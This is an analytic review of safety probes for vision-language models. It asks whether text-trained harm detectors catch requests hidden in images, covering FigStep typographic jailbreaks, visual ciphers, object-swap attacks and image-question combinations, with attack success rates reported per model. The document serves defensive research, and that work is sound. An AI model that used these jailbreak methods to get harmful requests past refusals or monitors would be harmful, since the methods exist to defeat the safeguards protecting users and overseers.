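The text's appearance complicates these comparisons. Sun and colleagues found that font choice could change accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, with handwriting the worst. Van Sprang and colleagues found almost no effect, probably because they counted only text that the models had read correctly. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), accuracy on knowledge questions was 15.2% lower on average with rendered text, but large, standard fonts nearly eliminated the difference. A probe tested only on clean black text could do worse on a screenshot or a handwritten note.

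### FigStep and what it showed

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attack that uses images of text. It puts a harmful request into an image as words and adds a neutral typed instruction. The paper tested six open models on 500 harmful questions and counted a success if any of five attempts got a harmful answer. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the questions were typed.

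Rendering the request as text in an image wasn't enough by itself. FigStep also rewords the request and changes the task. Gong and colleagues tested these parts separately on 50 questions, and the table gives the attack success rates.

| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| FigStep wording, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
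| Original question in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep wording in an image | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Putting the original question into an image made the attack less successful on LLaVA and CogVLM. Moving the FigStep wording into an image made the attack much more successful, though the CogVLM figures exaggerate the gain because that model handled prompts without an image badly, often replying that the image contained no such information.

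To see why the attack worked, the team wrote harmless questions on three of the topics and put the harmful and harmless questions into the same formats. They took the last layer's activations and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups when typed but mixed when shown as typographic images. In CogVLM, they mixed in every format.

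Gong and colleagues conclude that the models' safety training doesn't cover visual input, but their t-SNE plot isn't strong enough evidence for that. t-SNE can hide a difference that lies along one direction, which is the kind a linear probe detects. The plot also uses the last layer, which mainly prepares the next word, and FigStep prompts ask for answers that begin in much the same way whether or not the topic is harmful. An earlier layer could have separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

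Newer models resist FigStep better, though unevenly. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* tested it on a different set of harmful requests, with one attempt per request. FigStep succeeded on 3.0% of requests with GPT-5.2, 4.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% with Qwen3-VL-235B. The rate was only 11.3% with the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

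### Embedding distance and attack success

Two studies from April 2026 tried to predict which typographic images succeed as jailbreaks. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts that already contained jailbreaks, both as typed text and as images. They varied the font size from 6 to 28 pixels, then rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded the 20-pixel images. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an answer as a success if it contained any useful harmful information.

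For each image, a separate embedding model turned the picture and its text into two vectors of length one, *u* and *v*. The researchers measured the distance between them:

d = ‖u − v‖, which means d² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

A smaller distance therefore means a higher cosine similarity. The table gives average distances from one embedding model, JinaCLIP, and attack success rates for some of the conditions.

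| Condition | Distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | – | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| 6-pixel font | 1.265 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8-pixel font | 1.242 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10-pixel font | 1.192 | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20-pixel font | 1.115 | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28-pixel font | 1.090 | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
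| Rotated 30° | 1.150 | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 1.173 | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Moderate blur | 1.162 | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 1.244 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 1.227 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often when the embedding of the image was closer to that of its text. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between this distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 with JinaCLIP, and from −0.81 to −0.93 with a second embedding model built on Qwen3-VL. Across the visual changes, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99.

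These correlations mostly reflect whether the models could read the text. Each font-size correlation uses only twelve averages, and the two smallest fonts have both the largest distances and the lowest success rates. Without those two fonts, the published averages give correlations between about −0.6 and +0.8, and the correlations for GPT-4o and Claude become positive with both embedding models. The remaining differences among readable fonts may also be partly noise. The team reports the plain 20-pixel condition twice, with success rates for Qwen3-VL of 48.2% and 43.4%.

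Distance doesn't predict the effect of every visual change either. Moderate blur increased the distance slightly more than a 30° rotation did, yet the success rate on Mistral hardly changed with the blur and roughly halved with the rotation. The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but the success rate on Claude also fell by more than half, from 18.0% in the matching baseline to 8.3%.

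The typed prompts succeeded more often than the images in all four models, by a wide margin in GPT-4o and Claude. This seems to contradict FigStep, but 23% of the prompts contained strings that an algorithm had optimised as typed tokens, and such strings may stop working in an image. On GPT-4o, the success rate of prompts with these strings fell from 76.4% when typed to 4.9% in images. The rate for more ordinary jailbreak prompts also fell, from 10.1% to 2.2%.

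These distances don't directly show what a probe would detect, because they come from separate embedding models rather than from the activations of the four models under attack.

### Two reasons an attack can fail

A typographic attack can fail because the model couldn't read the request or because it read the request and refused. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tried to separate these causes in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*. Their study uses the same correlation data as the earlier result, so it doesn't replicate that result, but it adds an intervention. They made small changes to degraded images to bring the image embeddings closer to the text, then sorted the failures into unreadable text, explicit refusals and everything else.

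The test used 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images. With a 6-pixel font, GPT-4o could not read 35 of the prompts and refused 10. After the changes, the number it could not read fell to 10, but refusals rose to 28 and only one attack succeeded. GPT-4o evidently recognised much of the harm once it could read the words.

Changing heavily blurred images to bring them closer to their text raised the attack success rate against Claude from 0 to 28%, mainly because empty responses fell from 39 to 14. When the text was rotated by 90°, the success rate rose to 22% and refusals fell from 27 to 19. The changes may therefore make an image more readable and also weaken refusal. But on images with blur, noise and low contrast, the success rate against Mistral fell from 86% to 74%, and its refusals rose from one to seven.

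The samples are small and biased towards showing an increase, because the researchers chose prompts that had just failed on GPT-4o and Claude. A few would probably have succeeded on a second try without any changes. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful control.

Nor can answers alone show what a probe would have detected. For a guarded model, three outcomes need separating:

| Outcome | Transcription | Probe score | Response |
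|---|---|---|---|
| Not read | Wrong or missing | Low | No useful answer to the request |
| Read but not flagged | Correct | Low | May answer or refuse |
| Flagged but answered | Correct | High | Answers |

A low probe score is reasonable if the model can't read the request in the image, so counting such images as missed harm makes the probe look worse than it is. If the model reads the request and the probe doesn't flag it, the probe has failed, even if the model refuses. A flagged request counts as a success for the probe even if the model answers it. The Cisco team recorded only responses in both studies, so a harmful answer in their data doesn't show whether a probe would have flagged the request.

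### A fair test

To test whether a probe trained on typed text also works on text inside images, researchers could use pairs of similar sentences, one harmful and one harmless, such as "open my neighbour's front door without a key" and "open my own front door without a key". They would present each sentence once as typed text and once as an image, with the same typed instruction both times. The typed version should include a blank image of the same size, because Zhang and colleagues found that attaching a white canvas can change whether a model refuses. In a separate run, the model would transcribe each image to show whether it can read the words that make the request harmful or harmless.

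A single text-trained probe would then score all four versions at every layer, with its threshold fixed on typed prompts. Let H and B be the average scores of the harmful and harmless sentences. Two numbers would summarise most of what happens at a layer:

offset = B(rendered) − B(typed)

lost separation = [H(typed) − B(typed)] − [H(rendered) − B(rendered)]

Moving the threshold can correct an offset in the probe's scores, but it can't restore lost separation between harmful and harmless requests. The researchers would therefore need to measure both the offset and the separation, along with AUROC, recall and false alarms.

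Scoring every layer would show whether the probe was applied too early in the model. If the scores don't separate harmful from harmless requests at any layer, even though the model transcribes the text correctly, then the model doesn't represent the harm in a form this probe can detect.

A search turned up no study that ran this full comparison, although one may exist. Gong and colleagues came closest. They included harmless controls in the same formats, but they plotted only one layer and trained no probe. Zou and colleagues included written keywords in their test of text-trained probes, but they combined them with ordinary pictures and used captions instead of the exact words. Wei and colleagues also included images of harmful keywords, but they measured a refusal direction, not a harmfulness direction. *OMNIGUARD* includes typographic benchmarks, but a benchmark result alone doesn't show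 whether a sentence gets the same probe score when it is typed as when it is rendered in an image.

A text-trained probe would probably do better on legible text in images than on harmful pictures, at least in recent models. Li and colleagues tested ten models, which refused most harmful requests written in images, so information about the harm often reaches whatever drives refusal. It is still unknown whether that information lies along the probe's direction and puts the request on the right side of the probe's threshold.

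### Transcribing the image first

A simpler approach is to have the model transcribe the image, then run the probe on the transcription as typed text. If the transcription is exact and the rest of the prompt is the same, the probe's score will be the same as for the typed request. The offset disappears because the probe no longer reads activations from an image.

Models often transcribe text in images accurately enough for a text-trained probe to work on the transcript. The 15 models tested by van Sprang and colleagues copied between 70.3% and 99.0% of clean images perfectly, and a probe usually still works despite a wrong letter or two. Low resolution is a bigger problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 94.3% of another set of images perfectly at high resolution, but 57.4% at low resolution.

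Transcription should be a separate step from answering. When Sun and colleagues asked for a transcription and a solution in the same response, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on maths problems fell from 42.5% to zero. With two steps, it rose to 87.9%, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 68.2%. These figures measure how accurately the models answered, not how well a probe detects harmful requests. A guard could use the transcription only for the probe and let the model answer from the original image.

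Accurate transcription doesn't help much if the text classifier is weak. Gong and colleagues extracted the words from FigStep images with a standard text-recognition tool, which succeeded about 89% of the time. But Llama-2-7B-Chat flagged only 40% of the extracted texts as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. Part of the reason may be that three of the ten topics were legal, financial and health advice, which a classifier could reasonably consider harmless. FigStep's wording also differs from that of an ordinary question. A text-trained probe might do better or worse, but any weakness it has on typed prompts with unusual phrasing would carry over to the extracted text.

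An external tool may also miss text that the model can read. FigStep still succeeded 52 to 68% of the time on three models when the team made the words almost the same colour as the background. Having the guarded model transcribe the text should narrow this gap, but the extra generation step uses up much of the compute that a probe saves.

False alarms could also rise, because words in an image aren't always a request. A user might upload a news report about a burglary and ask for a summary. The transcription would describe how the thieves got in, and a probe trained on short requests could flag that description as a harmful request. Giving the probe the user's typed question along with the transcription should help. A system could also score the original image prompt and flag a request if either score is high, but if each check has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate could reach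 2%.

The main limitation of transcription is that it keeps only the words. In Sun and colleagues' tests, several models scored zero on programming tasks after transcription, apparently because it removed the indentation the code needs. A harmful request can also depend on the rest of the image. If a photo shows an arrow pointing to a neighbour's lock and the words "how do I open this one?", the transcription contains only a harmless question. A visual cipher, which replaces words with symbols, may leave nothing recognisable to transcribe.

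## Harm implied by a scene or split between image and question

Transcribing the words in an image can't reveal harm that those words don't state. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example from SIUO, a benchmark of 167 image-and-question pairs. A user with very cold hands asks for the warmest spot to put them completely into, and the picture shows an open fire. The question would be harmless with a picture of a basin of warm water, and a photo of a fire is ordinary, so the danger comes only from the combination. A probe can detect it only if the model's activations encode the possibility that the user will put their hands in the flames.

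Replacing the image with a caption wouldn't necessarily help a text-trained probe. If the prompt is "a campfire" followed by the question, the model still has to infer the danger, and most probes learn from requests with openly harmful wording. The probe might therefore miss the typed version too, in which case the image isn't the cause of the miss.

The activations the probe reads won't represent the danger if the model never infers it, or infers it only at a later layer or token position. If the model infers the danger in time but recommends the fire anyway, the probe might still detect it.

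Image-question pairs that are harmful only in combination are hard to produce. Lee and colleagues prompted a large vision-language model to write such a question for each of 122,218 ordinary photographs. It declined for 93.2% of them. Of the 8,211 questions it wrote, only 710 passed the team's checks. Another 3,244 failed because they sounded harmful even without the picture, and a text-trained probe could do well on a benchmark with many questions like these without using the images.

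### The same hidden request in text and in pictures

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* compares text and images more directly. It hid the harmful part of 159 requests in four ways: using a cipher, putting a harmless object where a dangerous one belonged, changing a word on something like a book cover, or posing a riddle. Each visual version had a text counterpart, with the object and word replacements sharing the same one. Three judge models rated the answers. The table gives attack success rates for text, then pictures. A request counts as answered if any of several attempts worked.

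| Model | Cipher | Object replaced | Word replaced | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9% | 8.1 / 4.1% | 8.1 / 12.9% | 39.6 / 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5% | 58.8 / 52.0% | 58.8 / 32.8% | 67.9 / 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5% | 19.0 / 45.6% | 19.0 / 48.6% | – / 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2% | 16.9 / 11.5% | 16.9 / 14.4% | 24.5 / 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4% | 39.0 / 41.1% | 39.0 / 58.1% | 62.3 / 38.4% |
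| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2% | 29.5 / 35.6% | 29.5 / 51.5% | 51.6 / 29.6% |

Whether pictures were more dangerous than text depended on the attack and the model. Claude was much more vulnerable to the visual cipher than to the typed one, but the other models showed little difference. Riddles were more dangerous as text in all five models tested on both versions.

The riddle result mostly reflects how hard the pictures were to interpret. When the riddles changed from text to pictures, the share of responses that the judges rated as misunderstandings rose from 25% to 60% for Claude, and by 14 to 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and the two Qwen models. In most of these failures the model hadn't inferred the harm, so a low probe score would be correct. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that take images and sound, similarly adjusts its attack success and refusal rates for inputs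 that a model fails to understand.

Visual ciphers were harder for Claude to decode than typed ones, and Claude also seems to have refused them less often when it did decode them. It refused 95.2% of attempts with typed ciphers and misunderstood 0.6%, while with visual ciphers it refused 45.8% and misunderstood 37.2%. Excluding the misunderstood attempts, it refused 96% of the typed ciphers and 73% of the visual ones.

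The prompts told the model to interpret the hidden content before carrying out the task, so it could write out the harmful sentence in the first line of its answer. Nobody checked whether the model had already decoded that sentence by the end of the prompt. If it hadn't, a probe on the last prompt token would read too early to detect the harm, even at the best layer.

It's also debatable whether a probe should flag all of these requests. By the published percentages, 11 of the 13 visual-cipher requests that GPT-5.2 answered were for misinformation. Another request in the set was for tools that collect email addresses. A probe trained on plainly dangerous requests could reasonably give some of these low scores.

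### A weaker refusal signal

The same team checked the activations of two Qwen models for signs of the hidden meaning. In Qwen3-VL-32B, activations for openly harmful images pointed moderately towards refusal. When the researchers replaced the dangerous object with a harmless one, this signal nearly disappeared in the late layers, even though the request was still about the original object.

The researchers converted the last token's activation at each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B into word probabilities, much as Xu and colleagues had done. They used 20 images of dangerous objects and edited copies in which a harmless object replaced the dangerous one but the surroundings stayed the same. In the early and middle layers, words for the harmless object became more likely. In somewhat later layers, words such as "weapon" and "bomb" remained likely, and the harmless words recovered only in the final layer.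 The harmless words were mostly readable from the part of the image showing the new object, and the dangerous ones often from its surroundings.

The researchers suggest that the model infers the dangerous object from context but doesn't refuse. If so, a probe at the right layer might detect the harm. But the two measurements come from different models. The word test asked only for a one-word description of the object, without the harmful request, and a readable word such as "bomb" doesn't show that a harmful request would be readable too. Judges also rated roughly 45 to 63% of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses to the edited images as misunderstandings, so the refusal signal may be weak partly because the model often failed to infer the object.

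*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) also reports that the refusal signal shrinks in the middle layers of models that take several modalities, although the refusal direction is still shared across modalities. If a harmfulness signal shrank in the same way, harmful requests could fall below a text-trained probe's threshold without any change in their ranking, as can happen with a constant offset.

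The paper's method uses small added networks to set how much to strengthen the refusal signal for each input. It raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models had often inferred the harm without refusing, because the added networks may have learned to detect harm themselves.

### Noticing the fire but not the danger

In a pilot test for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests that stated the harm in text but only 53.3% of requests where the harm depended on the image. The team then read 200 unsafe responses, half from prompts that paired a harmless question with an unsafe image and half from SIUO, where the image and question are each harmless alone.

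In 37% of the failures, the response didn't account for the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, the response addressed that part but didn't treat it as dangerous. In the cold-hands example, a failure of the first kind would be general advice to put them all the way into the warmest spot, with no mention of the fire. A failure of the second kind would name the fire as the place to put them.

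In the first group, the model seems not to have inferred the harm. The second group is harder to classify because a model can recognise a fire without connecting it to burned hands. The 63% figure therefore doesn't show how often a probe would have found a signal of danger.

The researchers also measured attention in the layers that drive refusal. For openly harmful text, the harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens. For failed requests with an unsafe image, the risky image tokens received 2.98% of the attention to image tokens. They conclude that the model doesn't attend to visual risks enough, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because they depend on what fraction of the tokens is harmful. For example, evenly spread attention would give 2 harmful words out of 12 a share of 16.7%, and 8 risky image tokens out of 280 a share of 2.9%.

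Their intervention is more informative: they took the average activation for typed harm that the model refused, subtracted the average for implied harm that it didn't refuse, and added the difference to the model's activations. This made the models refuse more. At most layers it affected harmless requests too, but at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, it raised the tendency to refuse much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. Both layers come just before the ones that drive refusal.

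The team then trained a refined version of this direction, called SRT, while leaving the models' weights unchanged. On SIUO, SRT lowered unsafe responses from 46.7% to 19.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% in Gemma-3-12B. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% in Qwen and from 33.7% to 61.0% in Gemma, so the models weren't simply refusing everything. Scores on general tests hardly changed, though one of those tests, MM-Vet, is weak evidence because the team had used all of its questions as harmless training examples.

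SRT also increased attention to the risky parts of images. So in many of the original failures, the model probably could have connected the image with the danger but hadn't done so before its refusal layers. A probe on the unmodified activations might then have little to detect.

ShiftDC, the correction that copies a caption's safety signal, helped much less. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered unsafe responses on SIUO only to 42.5%. On another set of pairs whose parts were each harmless alone, it raised attack success from 56.7% to 86.5%. It may have helped so little on SIUO because captions such as "a campfire" contain no danger signal to copy, but that doesn't explain why it made the second set worse.

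An easier approach might be to get the model to assess the danger before the probe reads its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* did something similar by adding a classification instruction to each request. A test on pairs like the fire and the cold hands would show whether the instruction leads the model to combine the image and question before the probe reads the activations.

### Scene states and six other kinds of input

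A question can refer to an activity without naming its purpose. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 75 pictures of situations before, during or after a harmful activity. They paired each picture with a question about it and rendered the picture in five visual styles. Eight models gave harmful help in 45.6 to 72.3% of cases. The criterion was fairly lenient, because a response that scored 3 out of 10 for harmfulness could count as harmful if it also fitted the harmful goal and gave enough detail.

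The team used a score adapted from HiddenDetect, a jailbreak detector, to compare these inputs with six other kinds: the typed harmful requests, typographic images from FigStep, optimised images and three other visual attacks. To compute the score, they converted an activation into word scores and measured their cosine similarity with a list of words about refusal and risk.

At the end of the prompt, the layer-by-layer scores for scene states were closest to those for ordinary pictures related to a harmful request. But in the last third of the layers, scene states scored about 0.002 lower than those pictures in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the difference was about 0.001 and not statistically significant.

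It's hard to tell from these scores whether the models inferred the harm. The comparison included no harmless scenes, so a difference of 0.002 could be large or negligible for a detector. The list also mixes words for refusal with words for risk. When the researchers separated them, the differences remained in the two Qwen and InternVL models, so both signals were weaker for scene states. That's consistent with the models inferring the harm weakly or late, but it doesn't show that they failed to infer it.

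The comparison also changed once the models began to answer. After eight tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B's own answers, scene states scored 0.0033 lower than optimised images. When the researchers made every answer start with the same eight tokens, scene states scored about 0.0003 higher. In InternVL3.5-8B, changing the shared opening reversed whether scene states or ordinary related pictures scored higher. A detector that uses early answer tokens may therefore respond to the wording of the answer as well as to the danger in the prompt.

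### What near-perfect detection shows

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can represent implied harm without that representation controlling whether it refuses. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,420 examples, half with implied harm and half harmless, which raised safe responses on SIUO from 26.3% to 69.5%. They then made four versions of each SIUO pair by combining the original or a harmless picture with the original or a harmless question. In the cold-hands example, only the version with both the fire and the original question should count as harmful.

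The researchers fitted directions to half of the SIUO items and tested them on the other half. They also removed each direction from the activations to see whether the model would stop responding safely. The table gives some of the results.

| Direction or directions removed | AUROC | Change in safe responses | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 1.00 | −7.5 points | 98.8% |
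| Difference of means, adjusted for spread | 1.00 | −2.5 points | 99.5% |
| Plain difference of means | 0.83 | −11.7 points | 99.1% |
| Four random directions | 0.68 | −10.5 points | 95.4% |
| LEACE, which erases all linear traces | 0.87 | −26.3 points | 5.5% |

Removing the best detection directions affected safety no more than removing random ones. The smaller differences are probably noise, since two methods that compute almost the same average difference lowered the rate of safe responses by 5.0 and 11.7 points. LEACE had a larger effect, but it left very few responses coherent.

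Another direction did control refusal. The researchers found it by calculating which activation changes would most affect the model's preference for refusing implied harm. Steering against it left 18.7% of responses safe, compared with 67.8% for a random direction, and nearly all responses remained coherent. The same steering also made the model answer more requests whose text was openly harmful. Refusing openly harmful text and refusing implied harm therefore seem to share part of a mechanism in this model, even if a detector needs a different direction. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) similarly reports that the best layer for a probe isn't the best one for steering in three models that take text, images and sound.

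In this model, then, harm that it inferred and didn't act on is plausible for the unsafe responses that remain. But the near-perfect AUROC doesn't prove that the model inferred the combination. Let τ be the effect of the fire picture on the activation, ρ the effect of the question about cold hands, and ξ the extra effect that appears only when they occur together. Because of how many examples of each version the team used, their plain difference of means is

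v = ξ + 3/5 (τ + ρ)

A probe could separate the harmful pair using τ and ρ alone, as the invented scores in the middle column show.

| Picture and question | Adds separate effects | Uses the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Warm water, "What colour is this?" | 0 | 0 |
| Fire, "What colour is this?" | 2 | 0 |
| Warm water, "Where can I put my hands?" | 2 | 0 |
| Fire, "Where can I put my hands?" | 4 | 4 |

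A threshold of 3 separates the harmful pair in both columns. We can isolate the combined effect by adding the scores in the first and last rows and subtracting those in the second and third, which gives 0 for the first probe and 4 for the second. The first probe would probably also flag a picture of a fire paired with the sensible question "How far away should I hold my hands?"

Lee and colleagues describe a direction that cancels the separate effects in this way, but they leave it out of their main comparison. Its AUROC would be better evidence that the model infers the danger. They also trained all their probes on labelled image-and-question pairs, using a model already fine-tuned to refuse this kind of harm. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model infers the danger before it answers, or that a text-trained probe could detect it.

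### Reading the model while it answers

If the model infers the danger only while writing its answer, a probe can read the answer tokens instead of the prompt. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) argues that vision-language models often recognise harm late. In two models, refusals and warnings tended to come near the end of the response, especially when the models were allowed longer responses. In the cold-hands example, a model might recommend the flames and then warn about burns. Such late warnings are consistent with the model recognising the harm late, but they may also be stock phrasing.

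Before each new token, the detector in *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear classifier to read the final-layer activation at the last position. The researchers trained it by labelling only the state just before the first clearly risky word as dangerous, and using states from the prompt and earlier in the answer as safe examples. If the score exceeds a threshold, a small set of extra weights switches on from the next token and steers the model towards a safe continuation.

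The one-token delay matters because the model has already computed the current token's probabilities when the classifier scores it. A label placed too early makes the system interrupt harmless answers, while one placed too late lets harmful text through. In "you could put your hands in the fire", it isn't obvious whether the danger begins at "hands", "in" or "fire". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that harm can emerge gradually, with no single correct starting point.

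That classifier was trained on conversations with images, so it doesn't test transfer from text. But a text-trained probe may do better on the model's answers than on harm implied by a prompt, because an answer such as "put your hands in the fire" states the danger in ordinary words. Those words get their vectors from the same embedding table as typed text, though the activations at their positions can still draw on the image.

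Developers would have to train the probe on typed conversations that include both harmful answers and refusals. A probe trained only on requests might score "don't put your hands in the fire" as highly as the harmful advice. Developers could set the probe's threshold on typed conversations, apply it unchanged to answers about images, and record how many tokens before the first harmful detail the probe flags the answer. If it flags the answer only after the model has written the dangerous advice, it detects the harm no earlier than a classifier that reads the text.

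### Classifying the answer

A classifier that reads only the written answer works the same way whether the request arrived as text, a picture or a cipher. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* tested a small classifier of this kind, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on responses to visual ciphers. The classifier flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals. The test didn't include ordinary helpful answers, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier would raise in normal use.

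Filters that check the question and image separately did much worse in tests by Wu and colleagues. They used an automated attack that turns harmful requests into pictures of scenes paired with innocuous questions. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, flagged none of the questions, leaving attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B at 87.25%. Filters for unusual wording lowered it only to 81%. ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier, blocked 21.8% of the pictures. We'd expect such low rates if the harm is in the combination of question and image. The researchers didn't test a classifier that reads both together, or one that reads the answer.

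A classifier that reads only the answer can also miss harm. If the user asks "Can I put my hands right in it?" and the model says "Yes, all the way", the answer contains no sign of danger. The classifier needs the question and either the image or a reliable description of it, and must then make the same inference as the model. Long instructions usually contain more evidence than a short yes, but some published answers to hidden requests kept the placeholders instead of naming the dangerous thing, which could make them harder to classify.

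Checking the response also takes time and computing. The model has to start answering before a classifier can detect harm, so a system that shows words as the model writes them may reveal some harmful advice before the classifier flags it. Holding back a short stretch of text would reduce this risk but make every answer slower to appear. A prompt probe could still stop openly harmful requests before the model answers, leaving the classifier to catch harm that becomes clear only in the response.

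Both checks may miss a harmful goal that a user splits across several conversations. Wu and colleagues' automated attack sometimes asks about different stages of an activity separately and joins the answers afterwards. Each question and answer could look acceptable on its own, so a detector would have to compare conversations to find the harm.

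## Detectors advertised as working across modalities

Some detectors read a model's activations on the prompt to catch harm before the model starts writing, and they cover images or speech as well as text. Their published scores are often above 90%, whereas the text-trained probes that Zou and colleagues tested caught only about 30% of harmful image requests. Much of the difference seems to come from the detectors' training data and the inputs their developers tested them on.

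### Choosing a layer with the U-Score

*OMNIGUARD* starts from the idea that some layers represent the same meaning similarly whether it arrives as English, Thai, a picture or speech. To find these layers, the researchers calculate a Universality Score, or U-Score, from matched pairs such as images and their captions:

U = mean cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − mean cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j

Here eᵢ is the activation for caption *i* and lᵢ the activation for its image, each averaged over all the tokens in the input. The first term compares images with their own captions, and the second compares them with other captions.

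Suppose we give a model a photo of a lock, a photo of a cake and a caption for each.

| Layer | Lock photo and its caption | Cake photo and its caption | Mismatched pairs, average | U-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The similarities are higher at layer A, but the wrong caption fits nearly as well as the right one there. Layer B therefore has the better U-Score.

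For images, the team used the vision-language model Molmo-7B and 517 examples from MM-Vet v2, which Molmo captioned. The U-Score peaked at layer 22 of 28. For speech, they used LLaMA-Omni 8B and 636 recordings with transcripts, and the score peaked at layer 21 of 32. They then trained a small neural network with two hidden layers on the averaged activations from the chosen layer.

A high U-Score doesn't guarantee that a text-trained classifier will work on images. Suppose two captions have the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their images have (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The U-Score is about 0.45, because each image resembles its own caption and not the other. But a probe with a weight of −3 on the last entry would score each image 6 lower than its caption. Re-centring the activations could remove this offset, but choosing the layer by U-Score doesn't.

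Choosing the layer by U-Score did help with text. On four collections of toxic and harmless text, the highest-scoring layer in Llama 3.3 70B gave an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 59.1 to 68.3% for three other layers.

### Separate classifiers for text, images and speech

*OMNIGUARD* trains separate classifiers on three different models, each with its own kind of input, rather than applying one text-trained classifier to other inputs. The image classifier learned from 3,024 harmful image-and-question pairs from JailBreakV-28K and VLSafe, and from the 517 harmless pairs in MM-Vet v2. The speech classifier learned from 2,800 typed prompts converted to recordings with Kokoro, a text-to-speech program. Because each classifier was trained on the same kind of input it was built to check, neither shows that a text-trained probe works on images or sound.

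The multilingual tests come closer to showing transfer. The team trained the text classifier on about half of 73 languages, 20 of which were artificial codes such as base64. On the other half, its accuracy averaged 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard, a safety model the team fine-tuned on the same languages. A similar test with speech would have been easy because the team had every training prompt in both typed and spoken form. They could have trained a classifier on LLaMA-Omni's activations for the typed prompts and tested it on the recordings.

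A change of format can make a classifier fail even within typed text. In another test, the researchers rewrote harmful and harmless prompts as Python code. A classifier trained on ordinary English got about half of them right, no better than guessing. Given fewer than five labelled examples in the new format, it got nearly all of them right.

This is what we'd expect if the new format had moved most scores to one side of the threshold while keeping the two classes separable. If images shift scores the same way, a few examples might be enough to adapt a text-trained classifier. But the harmful prompts were instructions from AdvBench and the harmless ones were online comments, so a few examples could also have taught the classifier to tell instructions from comments.

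### Recall without a false-alarm rate

The table shows the share of requests that the image classifier identified as harmful.

| Benchmark | Where the harm is | Identified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Words inside the image | 100% |
| HADES | Typed words, with a related image | 100% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Image and question together | 99.8% |
| VLSBench | Image and question together | 92.2% |
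| SafeBench | Typed words, with a related image | 91.6% |
| RTVLM | Image and question together | 89.0% |

*OMNIGUARD* reports an average accuracy of 95.44% across the six benchmarks. However, all six seem to contain only harmful requests, in which case accuracy is the same as recall. The scores of LLaVAGuard, a separate image-safety model in the same comparison, support this: 3.4% on FigStep and between 10.9% and 42.1% on the others. If half the items had been harmless, a model that rarely flags anything would have scored around 50%.

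The training data make high recall easy to achieve. Harmful pairs outnumbered harmless ones by nearly six to one, so a classifier that learned nothing from the activations would give every request an 85% chance of being harmful. At the usual threshold of 50%, it would flag them all and score 100% on this test.

All the harmless pairs came from MM-Vet v2, so the classifier could also have learned to recognize that collection. It would then flag most requests from other sources, including a harmless question about a holiday photo. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test it on harmless images from several other collections and report how many it flags.

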